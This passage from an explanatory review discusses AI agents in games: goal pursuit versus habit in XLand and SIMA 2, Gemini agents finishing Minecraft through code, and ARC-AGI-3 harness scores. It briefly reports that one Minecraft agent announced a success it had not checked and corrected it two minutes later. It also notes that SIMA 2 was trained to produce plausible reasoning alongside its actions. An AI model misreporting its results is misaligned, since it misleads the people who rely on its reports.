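Here η is the prior probability of each reward or policy. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to an agent that always found the target, and about 7% to one that got stuck when it started from a new position. But it also gave 99.99% to an agent that reliably went to the target's old location. The calculation can therefore show that behaviour is goal-directed without showing that the agent has the goal its designers intended. It also becomes impractical in large environments, because it requires a list of possible goals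 and policies.

Much of the XLand agent's flexibility looks like a small set of widely useful habits, which could support the other reading. The agent tags players who are holding an object related to its goal, whatever those players intend. It also threw objects about before it built its ramp, and Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been searching for a hidden ramp or just moving things around out of habit, as it does when nothing else works.

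The agent also kept a habit when it brought no clear benefit. In one game, it could put either of two spheres on a target floor. Both were equally far from the floor, but another player wanted one of them elsewhere. During training, the agent increasingly chose the sphere that the other player didn't want, although this didn't necessarily increase its own score. It had never trained on this game, so it had probably learned to avoid conflict in other games and carried the habit over.

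An agent can also respond to language without pursuing the goal the words describe. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes robot models that act on the scene regardless of the instruction from models that use the instruction to select a familiar movement. The second kind would pass a test with blank or swapped instructions but fail if the named object were somewhere new. SIMA 2's written reasoning doesn't rule this out, because the team trained the agent to produce plausible reasoning along with its actions.

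The XLand agent's behavior is best explained as a mixture of goal pursuit and habit. The goal input determines which conditions the agent tries to bring about and helps determine when it stops, while its methods come mostly from habits that worked in training. SIMA 2 might work similarly, but its published tests rarely include cases where the goal conflicts with a familiar cue.

An experiment could do so deliberately. Researchers would train one copy of SIMA 2 in a game where every campfire stands beside a shelter, and another where campfires and shelters are in unrelated places. They would then give both copies the instruction "Go to the campfire" in new situations:

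| Situation | Prediction if the agent holds the goal | Prediction if it repeats practised behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The campfire is far from the shelter | It searches for the fire | It goes to the shelter |
| The fire is in view, but something blocks the usual kind of route | It tries another way round | It keeps pushing forward or gives up |
| The fire moves just before the agent arrives | It follows the fire | It stops at the old place |

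Researchers would need to compare the copies because Gemini's pretraining and the existing recordings may already link campfires with shelters. They would also have to record where the agent goes when it fails, to distinguish goal misgeneralisation, such as walking directly to an empty shelter, from a failure of capability, such as getting stuck on the way to the fire. The blocked route would help to show whether the agent has a real goal or a well-learned response to the word "campfire", provided the training recordings contained no similar detour.

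*SIMA 2* doesn't report an experiment of this kind. Its closest demonstration is one in which the user told the agent to do the opposite of every instruction, and it went left when told to go right. But Gemini Pro wrote the instructions that SIMA 2 received in that demonstration, so SIMA 2 may simply have followed an instruction to go left.

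## General models that play without game training

SIMA 2's team had to train Gemini on human recordings and then with RL before it could play. A newer Gemini model has since finished a much longer game as a general-purpose coding agent. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) describe how four agents running Gemini 4 Argon killed the Ender Dragon, the usual definition of completing Minecraft. The agents took 27 hours and 14 minutes, wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. MineDojo, the collection from which the SIMA Team took its 50 Minecraft tasks, had listed killing the dragon among its most ambitious goals.

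### The Minecraft run

To reach the dragon, a player has to make tools, build a portal to a second world called the Nether, and collect materials there from two kinds of monster. The player uses these materials to find an underground stronghold and open a portal to the End, where the dragon lives.

The agents received one paragraph about the objective, with no strategy or assigned roles. Their general instructions were to check the result of each action, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory.

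| Time into the run | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 h 10 min | One agent proposes a division of labour |
| 1 h 42 min | The team opens the portal to the Nether |
| About 5 h 30 min | The team has 15 ender pearls, one of the two materials |
| 10 h 46 min | An agent calculates where the stronghold is |
| 13 h 17 min | The portal to the End opens |
| About 21 h | An agent points out that crystals are healing the dragon |
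| 27 h 14 min | The dragon dies |

The search for the stronghold shows what a general model can bring to a game. An item called an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when a player throws it. One agent threw two from different places, and its programs recorded their flights every 50 milliseconds. Each throw gives a line on the map, p + t·u, where p is the starting point, u the direction and t the distance. The program then solved

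p₁ + t₁u₁ = p₂ + t₂u₂.

One line started at (17.5, −164.5) with direction (0.324, −0.946) and crossed the other line about 1,280 blocks away, at (432, −1376). The portal room was at (463, −1406), 43 blocks from the crossing. The agent needed to know what the item does, but the rest was geometry and programming, which a model can learn without playing any game.

Knowledge from pretraining helped less in the End. Minecraft guides routinely explain that the crystals heal the dragon, and Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the model knows a lot about the game. Still, the team spent more than seven hours in the End before one agent identified the crystals as the problem. The dragon killed the players 69 times in all.

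The agents kept what they learned during the run in notes and code. One agent warned the others about a quirk in the crafting commands nineteen minutes into the run. A function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs, written by all four agents. The Adaptive Agent also learned without changing its weights, but its memory held only a few minutes of experience, and only its own network could use that memory.

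The run used Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. It was also a single run, the first the researchers launched. A setup that succeeds only half the time would have a 50% chance of producing the same result, so one success is weak evidence of reliability.

Faldor and colleagues mention two earlier community projects in which AI had killed the dragon. In one, a Claude Opus 5 agent played on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level Minecraft tools. In the other, one model planned and another selected actions, playing in Peaceful mode in a fixed world chosen for speedruns. Gemini's world was randomly generated, and its agents wrote their own tools on top of a standard programming library.

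### Code in place of a keyboard

That library, Mineflayer, lets a program control a Minecraft character. The agents never saw the screen or pressed a key. Each wrote a short JavaScript program, ran it, read the text that came back and wrote the next one. Mining iron is a very different task through this interface:

| Step | Screen and keyboard, as in SIMA 2 | Mineflayer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the ore | Recognise it in an image | Look up its coordinates, even behind solid rock |
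| Reach it | Turn the camera, hold movement keys and correct the course | Ask the pathfinding plugin to plan and walk the route |
| Break it | Centre the block and hold the mouse button | Give a digging command |
| Check the result | Read the screen | Read the inventory as text |

The library exposed the number of the dragon's current behaviour phase, which the agents used to work out when to approach. A human player has to judge the phase from the dragon's movements.

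Mineflayer doesn't decide what to do or in what order, so the agents did their own planning. But it did help them keep up with a game that moves faster than Gemini responds, because their programs could react to events without another call to Gemini. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. Each player had a program running for only about 40% of the session and spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing code. Ordinary programs handled the moment-to-moment control in the Minecraft run, whereas a trained network handled it when Gemini Pro instructed SIMA 2.

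About 22% of those programs ended in an error. One announced a success that hadn't happened, because the agent had written the message without checking the outcome. The agent corrected the announcement two minutes later.

### Why untuned Gemini did badly in SIMA's games

In SIMA 2's training games, the untuned Flash-Lite model succeeded in only 3.2% of attempts and the untuned Pro model in 7.0%. The Minecraft run doesn't contradict those scores, because the two tests differed in almost every way.

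The interface probably matters most. The SIMA Team asked Gemini to turn images into key presses and mouse movements, which Mineflayer makes unnecessary. Faldor and colleagues themselves write that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder".

The models were also of different generations. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives the model of that name 53 points on a general intelligence index, 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was already newer than the models in *SIMA 2*.

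The evaluations also differed in how much time they allowed. Some of SIMA's tasks allowed as little as three seconds, and a model that failed one got no credit for succeeding later. The Minecraft agents could die and try again for as long as the run lasted. Each player died about once every 11 minutes on average, yet the run still counts as a success. Scoring each approach to the dragon as a separate attempt, as the SIMA Team scored its tasks, would have produced a very low success rate.

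The Minecraft agents had more support. They could save code, search their notes and recover items that a dead teammate had dropped. They also had a web search tool. None of their programs made a network request, but Faldor and colleagues don't report whether any agent used the search tool directly.

Two further tests would help separate the effect of the interface from that of the model. Gemini 4 Argon could attempt SIMA's tasks with a screen and keyboard, and an older Gemini could attempt Minecraft through Mineflayer. If Argon still scored in single digits on SIMA's tasks, the interface would account for most of the difference.

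### Pokémon and card games

General models have also finished games from screen images. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed with a "vision-only" harness. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a game and determines what the model receives at each turn and which actions it can take. The term "vision-only" suggests that this harness supplied pictures of the game and no data from the game's memory, which would make the run closer to SIMA 2's situation than the Minecraft run was.

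However, Pokémon battles are turn-based, so the game waits while the player thinks. Slay the Spire, a card game that GPT-5.6 Sol beat by operating a computer, is turn-based too. The model also completed a randomly generated challenge in the sequel. That game came out after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have read a guide to it, though it may well have read many about the original. These are individual successes, and OpenAI gives no failure rates.

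### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Prior knowledge is much less useful in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games' designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo command and clicks on cells. The prompt reads, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model has to discover the rules and what counts as winning.

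Suppose a person completes a level in h actions and a model in a actions. The model's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

with a cap for models that need far fewer actions than people. If h is 10, a model that needs 20 actions scores 25% and one that needs 100 would score 1%. In practice the test stops a model at about five times the human number, so finishing a level at the last moment earns about 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches people on the first three and fails the other two scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%.

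The squared formula is meant to penalise blind search, which can complete levels without any understanding of the game. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) tested an untrained program on an early preview of the benchmark. The program recorded every state it reached and worked systematically through untried actions. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, well ahead of the language models of the time.

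### Scores from March to September 2026

The official scores come from a semi-private set of 55 games, which are harder than the 25 public ones:

| Date | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Semi-private | Standard | 0.40% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
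| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March scores are from a revision published in April. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for Gemini and 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at the launch, when the human baseline was the second-best of ten players. The revised baseline is roughly the middle player among those who finished the level, but the models could hardly play by either measure.

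The harnesses differ mainly in what information they keep available to the model. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. OpenAI found that this harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again every turn, and that it also dropped the oldest moves once the history became too long. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. This almost tripled the score on the public games and cut the amount of text the model produced to a sixth.

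The 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2% come from different sets of games, so the higher score doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is better, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* sets the two side by side. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted the settings as fair because they are available to all of OpenAI's customers and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. A harness that researchers had built around a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one public game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

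ARC Prize now reports results with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning in the way its developer intended. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapter raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the maximum reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra reached its best score, 99.9%, at a lower effort, and still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

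Harnesses can't explain the whole rise since March, because the Standard scores rose too. Training on similar puzzles might explain part of it, since Claude Opus 5 was developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. It is therefore only an assumption that the newest models had no game training.

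Astra's play suggests more than trial and error. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It kept notes in its own compact notation on object positions, the rules it had inferred and its planned moves. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs to handle combat and moving guards.

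Writing code also helps smaller models. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first prize for open-source work on the benchmark to Tufa Labs, whose small language model plays by running Python on a representation of the game. As in Minecraft, a model can use its programming skill to play, provided that software can turn the game into data.

### The Adaptive Agent and ARC-AGI-3

AdA's tests and ARC-AGI-3 both require an agent to discover hidden rules with its weights fixed. They are hard in different ways:

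| | AdA in XLand 2.0 | A language model in ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Supplied as a formula | Never stated |
| Hidden rules | New combinations in a familiar format | Different mechanics in each game |
| Feedback | Exact reward at every step | The next frame and the current level |
| View and controls | First-person images, movement in 3D | A flat grid and a few discrete actions |
| Time | A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds | The game waits for each action |
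| Cost of exploring | None, if the last trial goes well | Every action lowers the score |
| Earlier learning | RL in XLand, with no text | Pretraining on text and code, then further training |

ARC-AGI-3 is a stricter test of working out an unfamiliar game than AdA's tasks, which all came from one generator. ARC-AGI-3's designers checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions, which would suggest that the games were too alike.

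AdA had to handle vision and movement at the same time as the rules. An agent in XLand can know which two objects to combine and still knock one off a ledge. A model that understands an ARC-AGI-3 puzzle can carry out its solution without such mistakes, because pressing a key always has the intended effect.

Memory had a large effect on Astra's scores, as it had on AdA's. Changing what the harness preserved raised Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort. But AdA had learned to use its memory for experiments through RL in XLand, while OpenAI's models had learned to reason over long conversations in other kinds of work. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that an ability learned in other work can carry over to unfamiliar games. They don't show which part of the training produced it, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published ablations of these models on the benchmark.

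### Genie 4 and control in real time

ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves out real-time control because its designers wanted to test reasoning, not reflexes. ARC Prize adds that the benchmark's games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. Google DeepMind's newest world model, Genie 4, does run in real time. People can move through its worlds with a keyboard and change the weather, characters or objects by typing.

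Gemini 3.8 Flash directs Genie 4's generation. It monitors the generated frames, divides a goal into steps, checks whether each step has happened and changes the plan if the user intervenes. In a robotics example from Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the larger Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene.

This kind of control differs from SIMA 2's. If the caption describes a robot picking up a pipette, Genie 4 has to generate images of that. Gemini doesn't need to find the right joint movements, and the generated robot may succeed where a real one would drop the pipette. The example tests whether Gemini can plan and follow events in a video, not whether it can operate a robot or play a game.

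Google DeepMind gives no success rates for these plans and no comparison with Genie 4 running without Gemini. The published measurements are of the generated world. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that a scene can stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. That is enough for SIMA 2 to practise walking to a mushroom, but far too short for a project like the shelter it built in ASKA, for which it had up to an hour. Google DeepMind also lists drifting details and interactions between several agents as unsolved problems.

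The company suggests that agents such as SIMA could learn new skills in Genie 4, but has published no results from such training. It also has not tested Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 4 Argon as the player in these worlds, where the model would see only images and have to respond by keyboard in real time.
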